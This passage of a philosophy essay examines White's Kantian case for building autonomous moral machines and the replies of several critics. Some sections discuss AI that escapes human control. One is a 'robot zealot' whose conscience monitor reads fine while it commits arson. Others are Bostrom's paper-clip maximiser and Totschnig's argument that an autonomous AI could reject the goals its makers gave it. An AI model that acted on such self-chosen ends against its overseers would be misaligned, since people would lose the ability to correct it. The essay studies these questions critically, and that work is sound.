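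White also draws from Kant a "formula from conscience", which forbids doing anything one knows may tempt others into acts for which they will later condemn themselves. One could object that this forbids building a Kantian machine, because White holds that a moral agent needs inclinations that conflict with duty, and the machine's makers would have to supply these temptations. But parents do the same to every child, and a formula that prohibited having children would be too strict to be useful.

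Tonkens's worst case is a machine that finds its own existence abhorrent. White replies that a moral agent must be able to feel such disgust, because Kant thought moral education could build on the dread of being contemptible in one's own eyes. This is a good answer if the machine is disgusted by what it has done. But Tonkens was worried about disgust at having been made, and to answer that worry, White relies on his earlier claim that making the machine was not wrong.

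### Versenyi and the duty to build

So far the argument shows at most that building Kantian machines is permissible. White turns to Laszlo Versenyi's "Can Robots Be Moral?" (1974) to argue that people should build them. The 2022 article's reference list on PhilArchive doesn't include Versenyi's paper, so White may have kept this part of the argument for the companion paper.

Versenyi starts from the same two formulas as Tonkens. A moral agent is an end in itself, whatever body it has. The moral law requires people to pursue moral ends, which need not be human ends, and if pursuing them leads to moral robots, the law supports making them. Someone who could further moral ends by making such robots but did not would be neglecting a natural gift. Nobody could will such neglect as a universal law, and it would also fail to respect humanity in one's own person.

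The argument about gifts is too weak to support a duty as specific as building autonomous machines. Kant thought people must develop their talents, but he left them wide choice about which ones, so a gifted engineer could fulfil this duty by building bridges. White seems to sense this problem. Early in the manuscript he promises to show that people are "categorically required" to create autonomous machines, but after presenting Versenyi he says only that it is "not at all clear" that such machines conflict with Kant.

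Benossi and Bernecker draw the opposite conclusion from Kant in *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics*. They argue that it is permissible to keep robots from becoming moral persons, because the intention behind doing so is consistent with respect for human life and its rational nature. They also deny that robots can meet Kant's standards for moral agency. Versenyi would object that they favour human ends over moral ones. But if a robot never becomes a person, it is hard to see whom people would disrespect by preventing it from becoming one.

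Versenyi thought that moral robots would not be perfectly safe, since nobody could build in all the knowledge this would require. He thought the only way to make them safe for people was to make them "morally isomorphic" with human beings, meaning the same in structure and programming. White adopts the idea but requires sameness only in what matters morally. Even if this succeeded completely, the robots would only be as safe as people, which is much less safe than machine ethicists wanted.

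### Moral standing

Tonkens left the burden of proof with those who want rights for machines. White accepts that burden and concludes that a machine with the right structure would be owed "(human) rights". Its dignity comes from identifying with the ends of the moral community. Any agent so motivated, artificial or natural, "earns its stake in those ends", while an agent with contrary motives loses its claim to membership.

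White departs from Kant in using the word "earns", since Kant thought that criminals keep their dignity because they remain capable of morality. White's standard is also supposed to apply to people, so a selfish man would lose his standing too. Elsewhere in the manuscript, White recalls how colonial powers withheld moral status from indigenous peoples. Those powers often said that the people they ruled had not yet shown themselves fit for it, and if standing must be earned, whoever does the judging can use the same excuse. White could avoid this by tying standing to the capacity for good will alone, but he would then have to grant it to badly behaved machines as well.

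### A conscience that people can read

Following Versenyi, White says at first that perfect safety "appears to be out of the question". He then describes a mechanism that he thinks makes "Perfectly reliable operation" possible, and by the end of the manuscript he promises it.

The agent imagines the outcome of each action open to it and compares that outcome with the best situation it can conceive for itself and others like it. It registers any gap between the two as tension and moves to reduce it, much as a molecule settles into its lowest-energy arrangement. Once the agent is in harmony with the kingdom of ends, it will be very hard to move away. White thinks engineers could measure this tension, as people can measure the tension in a spring. Besides the light that turns from blue to red, the robot would display a number on its chest that scored its past actions. Once people were satisfied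 with the readings, they might let the robot cover the panel.

White also agrees with Tonkens that a Kantian agent must be free to do wrong. Such an agent could still have a perfect record, just as an honest cashier could empty the till but never does. A guarantee that it will never do wrong is harder to reconcile with this freedom. If the robot's attraction to the ideal must always prevail, the robot resembles what Kant called a holy will, which follows the moral law without temptation. White's phrase "artificial moral angel" suggests something similar. But the agent Tonkens described is different, because it has to master rebellious inclinations.

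If the pull can be overcome, on the other hand, it does not guarantee perfect reliability, however strong it is. White's own remarks suggest that it can be. He proposes to measure an agent's dignity by the compulsion needed to overcome the pull, and he mentions the torture needed to break a man from his God.

White also changes what "reliable" means. His robot would always *attempt* the right action, whereas Tonkens's machine ethicists wanted right conduct. A robot nurse with the best intentions can still give the wrong dose. White could make his guarantee true by definition, much as *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* builds ethics into autonomy, so that any machine that went wrong would not count as autonomous. But that definition wouldn't help an engineer who needs to know in advance whether a particular machine is autonomous.

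The engineer was supposed to learn this from the readings. But they compare the robot's plans with the robot's own ideal, so they measure how well it lives up to that ideal, not whether the ideal is good. White imagines a "robot zealot" with an especially strong pull towards some ideal state of affairs. If that state is a world without cats, the robot could set fire to the house and its light would stay blue, because its plans would still match its ideal.

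Someone or something has to supply the conscience's ideal. White writes that the artificial conscience would check possible ends against "established ideal primitives" and forbid those that clash with them. If engineers establish these primitives, the conscience looks a lot like Arkin's governor, and Fourie would count its ideal as one more end that people have imposed. If the robot works them out for itself, nobody outside knows what a blue light means. White might reply that a robot that reasoned well would arrive at the right ideal, because the moral law is the same for all rational beings, but people would still need to know that the robot reasoned well before they could trust the light.

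Tuning robots by this measure could also make it unreliable. If engineers adjusted a robot until its light stayed blue, they could not tell from the panel whether they had improved its conscience or produced a robot whose strain no longer showed up where the sensor was.

White's more modest claim, that such readings would be "far more reliable" than people's knowledge of one another's intentions, is more plausible. Engineers can open a robot and test its parts, which nobody can do to a neighbour. But people do not have to display a readout of their conscience before others treat them with dignity, so White asks more of machines here than of people, though he wants a single standard for both.

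### The closing dilemma

White ends the paper by answering Tonkens's dilemma with one of his own. If people succeed in making fully autonomous moral agents, then "our ends – human, animal and AMA – remain open". If they fail, human and animal ends remain open. Since human and animal ends are certain to remain open either way, he asks, shouldn't people focus on universal ends instead of incremental means?

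This fails as an argument for building the machines, because a result that follows from both choices is not a reason to prefer either. The only difference between the two cases is that success adds the machines' own ends to the list. That counts in favour of building only if the world is better for having more moral agents, which White does not argue here. Perhaps he means something weaker, that ethicists should keep the final goal in mind instead of muddling through as Powers advised. But someone could keep that goal in mind and still decide never to build a moral machine.

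White's claim that human ends would stay open in both cases is also doubtful. If "open" means undecided, the claim is true but trivial. If it means that people could still reach their ends, then White has left out partial success, in which engineers make an agent with a strong will and a bad ideal. His zealot is such an agent, and a powerful one could stop people from reaching many of their ends.

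White gives a better reason for the work earlier in the manuscript. He says the "single most compelling reason" to study artificial moral agency is that it forces people to make morality explicit, which would help them teach virtue to one another. People could get that benefit even if the machine never worked. But this is a reason to work out what a moral agent would have to be like, which people could do without building one.

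## Replies to White and the dispute over artificial moral agents

White's two published papers have drawn one extended reply, Charles Lassiter's "Could a robot flirt? 4E cognition, reactive attitudes, and robot autonomy" (2022), which directly follows them in *AI & Society*. Stephen Cowley and Rasmus Gahrn-Andersen, who wrote the editorial for that group of papers, invited Lassiter to respond, and Lassiter thanks White for discussing the subject with him. His criticism probably concerns the argument that the two papers share, because he calls White's paper "Autonomous Reboot" in his acknowledgements, the part of the title common to both, and takes up both Aristotle and Kant in his notes.

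### The charge of functionalism

Lassiter concludes that White's view commits him to functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, regardless of what it is made of. On a simple functionalist account, pain is the state that bodily damage causes and that makes a creature wince and pull away, so anything with such a state is in pain, whether the state is in neurons or in silicon. Hilary Putnam, whose "The Mental Life of Some Machines" Lassiter cites, developed the idea in the 1960s by comparing mental states to the states of a computing machine.

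The manuscript gives Lassiter plenty of support beyond its remark that the mode of embodiment is beside the point. White writes that it does not matter what an agent's attraction to the moral ideal feels like, because the capacity to be in that state is enough for autonomy. He also considers the objection that human memory is organised by place only because of how the hippocampus evolved. He replies that the reverse is true, since any agent that acts from one point in space with limited powers would need a memory like that. This is a typical functionalist explanation, which starts from the job and treats the organ as one way of doing it.

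Lassiter thinks 4E cognition gives good reason to resist functionalism. Researchers in this tradition hold that thinking is embodied, embedded, enacted and extended, meaning that it depends on a particular body in a particular environment, happens through action, and may include things outside the body. A standard example is a fielder catching a high ball. The fielder can reach the right spot by running so that the ball appears to rise at a steady speed, without working out where it will land. The fielder's running and the ball's motion replace an inner calculation that a programmer might have used. If conscience works like this, engineers can't copy its structure from a person into a machine without the body, because the body is part of that structure.

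A functionalist can reply that a robot on wheels could catch the ball by the same method. The role then belongs to the whole system of robot, ball and field, but it is still a role. One of the four Es also rests on a functionalist argument. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in "The Extended Mind" (1998) that a forgetful man's notebook can be part of his memory because it does what memory does for other people. (Lassiter distances himself from them in a note.) So 4E research counts against the version of functionalism on which one can describe a mind fully without describing its body and surroundings, but it does not refute functionalism in general.

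It is not clear that White held that version. In the manuscript he relies on Francisco Varela, a founder of the enactive approach, and describes how an agent changes its "niche", the part of the world on which it then depends. He also quotes the claim that minds are "literally, inseparable" from bodies. Yet he makes "decoupling", an agent's ability to reduce the direct effect of its environment and act on constraints of its own, essential to autonomy. White could answer Lassiter that he is a functionalist about whole creatures in their surroundings. That would be a fair defence, but he could then no longer treat embodiment as irrelevant. He would have to say what a machine needs, what it could lose, and how its moral concern depends on either.

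### Autonomy as a matter of how people respond

Lassiter's alternative comes from P. F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). Strawson observed that people respond to one another's conduct with resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings, which he called reactive attitudes. Towards a small child or a person in delirium, they tend to suspend these and take an "objective" attitude, thinking about how to manage or treat the person. For Strawson, holding people responsible consists largely in having the reactive attitudes and does not require first proving that free will exists.

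Lassiter counts a machine as autonomous when members of the moral community respond to its actions with reactive attitudes. He applies the word to mental states and actions as well as agents, and an autonomous agent is one that believes, desires, intends and acts autonomously. He also takes seriously the possibility of a machine that is autonomous only in the way children are.

White's and Lassiter's views conflict over White's example of a robot that starts a fire and rescues the cat to look like a hero. If the neighbours thank the robot warmly, their gratitude makes it autonomous on Lassiter's account. On White's account it is not autonomous, because it doesn't care about anyone else's good. If the neighbours then learn that the robot started the fire and become furious, Lassiter can still call it autonomous, because fury is also a reactive attitude. Lassiter's view is more convincing on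 this part of the case. People blame an arsonist because they think the fire was the arsonist's own doing, and White's description of the bad man as "deranged not autonomous" sounds like an excuse.

But the neighbours might feel no resentment and ask the manufacturer to repair the robot, as they would with a faulty boiler. On Lassiter's account, the robot would then stop being autonomous, although nothing inside it had changed. A robot that rescued the cat while the whole street was away would get no gratitude, so it is unclear how its act could count as autonomous.

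White anticipates this problem when he says in the manuscript that people can grant or withhold moral standing for the wrong reasons, as colonial powers did with indigenous peoples. If Lassiter's account also applied to humans, the colonisers' contempt would have made the people they ruled less autonomous, which nobody should accept. Lassiter could reply that only appropriate attitudes count. Strawson's account leaves room for this, since people stop resenting someone who stepped on their foot when they learn that he was pushed. But Lassiter would then have to say what makes resentment of a machine appropriate. The obvious candidates are facts about the machine, such as whether it understood what it was doing, which are what White wanted to identify.

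White could accept that reactive attitudes are evidence of autonomy without accepting that autonomy consists in them. He comes close to this when he writes that people will know the moral robot "by its works, because we should live amongst them". Neighbours who have known a robot for years may judge it better than a stranger reading the light on its chest. But people also get angry at machines that aren't autonomous, such as printers, so the evidence needs some checking.

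### The rest of the reception

One philosophy index lists two citations of the 2022 article, though the count is undated. Such indexes miss many citing works and count passing mentions and self-citations the same as discussions, so the number is only a rough sign of the article's influence. Sison and Redín cite White without discussing his work.

Gahrn-Andersen's own paper in the same volume, "Seeming autonomy, technology and the uncanny valley", is close to White's in subject but is not a reply. It appeared online four days after White's article, and its reference list does not include him. Gahrn-Andersen extends Masahiro Mori's hypothesis that people find almost-human robots eerie, and argues that a technology such as HAL, the computer in the film *2001*, can be uncanny without looking human. He attributes this partly to people experiencing things as seemingly autonomous or as heteronomous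 before they form any theory about them. Both papers cite Ziemke, but White's concern is that the appearance of autonomy may mislead people about the real thing, while Gahrn-Andersen studies how people perceive robots, not whether robots have minds. Lassiter remarks that his own work and Gahrn-Andersen's are not far apart, although they come from different traditions.

### Whether anyone should build moral machines

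White thought machine ethicists were aiming at the wrong kind of artificial moral agent. Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins (2019) doubt there is a good reason to build any kind. They examine six reasons that people in the field have given, among them that such machines are inevitable, that they would prevent harm, and that building them would improve people's understanding of morality, which is the reason White found most compelling. They judge all six inadequate, put the burden of proof on machine ethicists, and recommend building safe and reliable machines instead.

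They answer the claim that artificial moral agents are inevitable by distinguishing between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. A therapy dog may be present at a difficult moment in a patient's care, but it does not decide on the treatment. Similarly, an AI system called Corti checks emergency callers' breathing for signs of a heart attack, but a human operator makes the decisions. By the same reasoning, White's cleaning robot does not need a conscience just because the house next door is on fire, and a smoke alarm that called the fire brigade might help the cat as much as the robot would.

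White would say that this turns machine ethics into the ethics of hammers. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could accept that description, but they share one of his complaints. White objected to calling a device that applies rules a "moral governor", and they similarly warn that calling a safe machine "moral" brings in many related ideas unnoticed.

Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan (2020) reply in "Making moral machines: why we need artificial moral agents". They agree that many machines that could harm people don't need to be moral agents, but they think some do. A self-driving car in an emergency, like some weapons, may have no time to consult anyone. Their artificial moral agent takes in information, makes ethical judgements and acts on them in new situations without a person's input at the time. This is Moor's explicit ethical agent, and they think it can be autonomous enough within a single domain,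 as a chess program is within chess.

Formosa and Ryan agree with White that people should build artificial moral agents, but they mean a much more modest kind. White would call their machine heteronomous, since its judgements come from an algorithm that others designed, and he would be appalled that their examples include weapons. The two defences do not depend on each other. A car may still need to decide quickly whom to protect even if White is wrong about autonomy. White's claim about what a moral agent is would not be affected if cars never needed to make such decisions, though he would still have to give van Wynsberghe and Robbins a reason to build one.

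In 2026, AI developers also had to decide how much independence to allow their models. Anthropic said that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight, according to Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (November 2026). Anthropic also trains Claude with a published constitution that explains the reasons for the conduct Anthropic wants. This is closer to moral education than Arkin's list of forbidden targets is, but Anthropic still decides what Claude is taught.

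### Whether a machine could have a moral life

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Robert Sparrow (2021) argues that the whole project misunderstands ethics. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, he imagines a man called Adam whose father, Zack, is in a coma. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, Zack will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they continue, Zack will probably live for another ten years in poorer health. Adam consults a phone app that can reproduce the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it recommends and sleeps well.

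Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out the interest on a mortgage, and Charles, who follows a mechanic's advice about his car. Brian and Charles behave sensibly, and if the advice turns out to be bad, they can tell themselves that they were not at fault. Adam can't, because the dilemma was his and not a general problem that someone else could have solved for him, so any remorse will be about his own decision. Sparrow also argues that the authority of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it, and that the most valuable advice comes from someone who has faced a similar choice. He ties notions such as wisdom and sincerity to the faces and bodies through which people understand one another. He concludes that machines could offer only a "shallow simulacrum" of ethics.

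The story of Adam shows that he should not hand over his decision. White could agree, because on his account each agent has its own conscience, so the story damages his position less than it might seem to. He wanted a machine that would face dilemmas itself rather than settle other people's. His cat rescuer has even begun to acquire a history through months of mornings with the neighbours' cat.

The argument from authority is harder for White to answer. Suppose a robot had lived through something terrible and learned from it, and its makers then copied its memory into a thousand new robots. It would be odd to say that all thousand had earned the right to be heard on the subject, yet on White's account they would have the same moral structure. White could reply that the copies had the wisdom without having earned it, and that wisdom is what matters to someone who needs advice. Sparrow would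 deny that anyone can have wisdom without having lived the life that produced it. Sparrow's view also counts against the number that White wanted to display on the robot's chest, because people do not recognise moral seriousness by a score.

### What autonomy would guarantee

John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim are closest to White on what autonomy means. Their paper, *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, begins from a distinction between behaviour and action. A mosquito's bite has only a biological explanation, and so does a hiccup. Holding one's breath to stop the hiccups has a second explanation, in terms of reasons, and this makes it an action. They then argue as follows:

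1. An action is autonomous if the agent's reasons for it can explain it.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are necessary conditions for reasons to be coherent.
4. So an autonomous action cannot be unethical.

The argument depends most on its third step, which Hooker and Kim support with a version of Kant's universal-law test. The test requires that an agent be able to believe its reasons would still make sense if everyone who had them acted the same way. Someone who lies for convenience fails, like Kant's insincere borrower. The office workers who lied to the police to protect Anne Frank pass, because their aim was to give nothing away, and they would have achieved it even if the police had disbelieved them. Hooker and Kim similarly derive a second principle, respect for other agents' plans. It allows a robot to pull someone out of the path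 of an unseen car, since the person planned to cross only if the road was clear.

White would welcome the conclusion and the single standard for people and machines. But he derives his own version from membership of a community, whereas Hooker and Kim use only the logic of one agent's reasons. They also say they do not mean to imply that anyone can or should develop autonomous machines, so they do not support his claim that the field should aim to build them.

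Their definition shares a weakness with White's. If unethical behaviour is never autonomous action, a thief who plans for weeks acts no more autonomously than a man with hiccups. That is hard to believe, and it makes it puzzling that people blame the thief but not the man with hiccups. Lassiter's account fits ordinary practice better here. Coherence may also be too weak to ensure that a robot cares about a stray cat, as White's is supposed to. A robot that killed stray cats because it disliked them could consistently accept that everyone with the same dislike would do the same, and a stray cat may have no plans of the kind that the second principle protects.

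In contrast, Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, keeps the idea of self-government but separates it from goodness. He rejects the engineers' use of "autonomous" for a machine that works unsupervised towards a fixed goal, and asks whether a machine could choose its own final goal. The usual answer is no, because a rational agent judges every action by its present final goal. Changing that goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it, so the agent will never want to change it. This is why Nick Bostrom could imagine an immensely capable AI turning the universe into paper clips without ever reconsidering its goal.

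Totschnig objects that this reasoning treats what an agent wants as separate from what it believes about the world. An agent understands its goal through its other concepts, so the goal may shift as the agent learns. The paper clip machine would eventually have to decide whether an object still counts as a paper clip when no paper is left to clip and nobody is left to clip it. He argues that an agent's understanding of the world also affects whether it considers a goal valid.

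Totschnig's example about meaning shows less than he needs, because working out what counts as a paper clip may only make the old goal more precise. The claim about validity is more important and more open to dispute, since an AI might learn everything about why people find its goal absurd and still keep it. But Totschnig needs to show only that a general AI could revise its goal, and people do sometimes change what they live for after learning something.

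If Totschnig is right, White gains an answer to Fourie, who holds that people impose an AI system's ends. A machine could begin with an imposed end and later reject it. But a machine that can reject a bad ideal might also reject a good one, which threatens White's guarantee of good conduct. White expects a machine that has adopted the kingdom of ends to be very reluctant to leave it, but Totschnig leaves open which law a fully autonomous machine would give itself and whether that law would include respect for human beings. White could reply that no sound reasoning leads away from the moral law, but he would have to show this for machines whose understanding of the world might differ greatly from ours.
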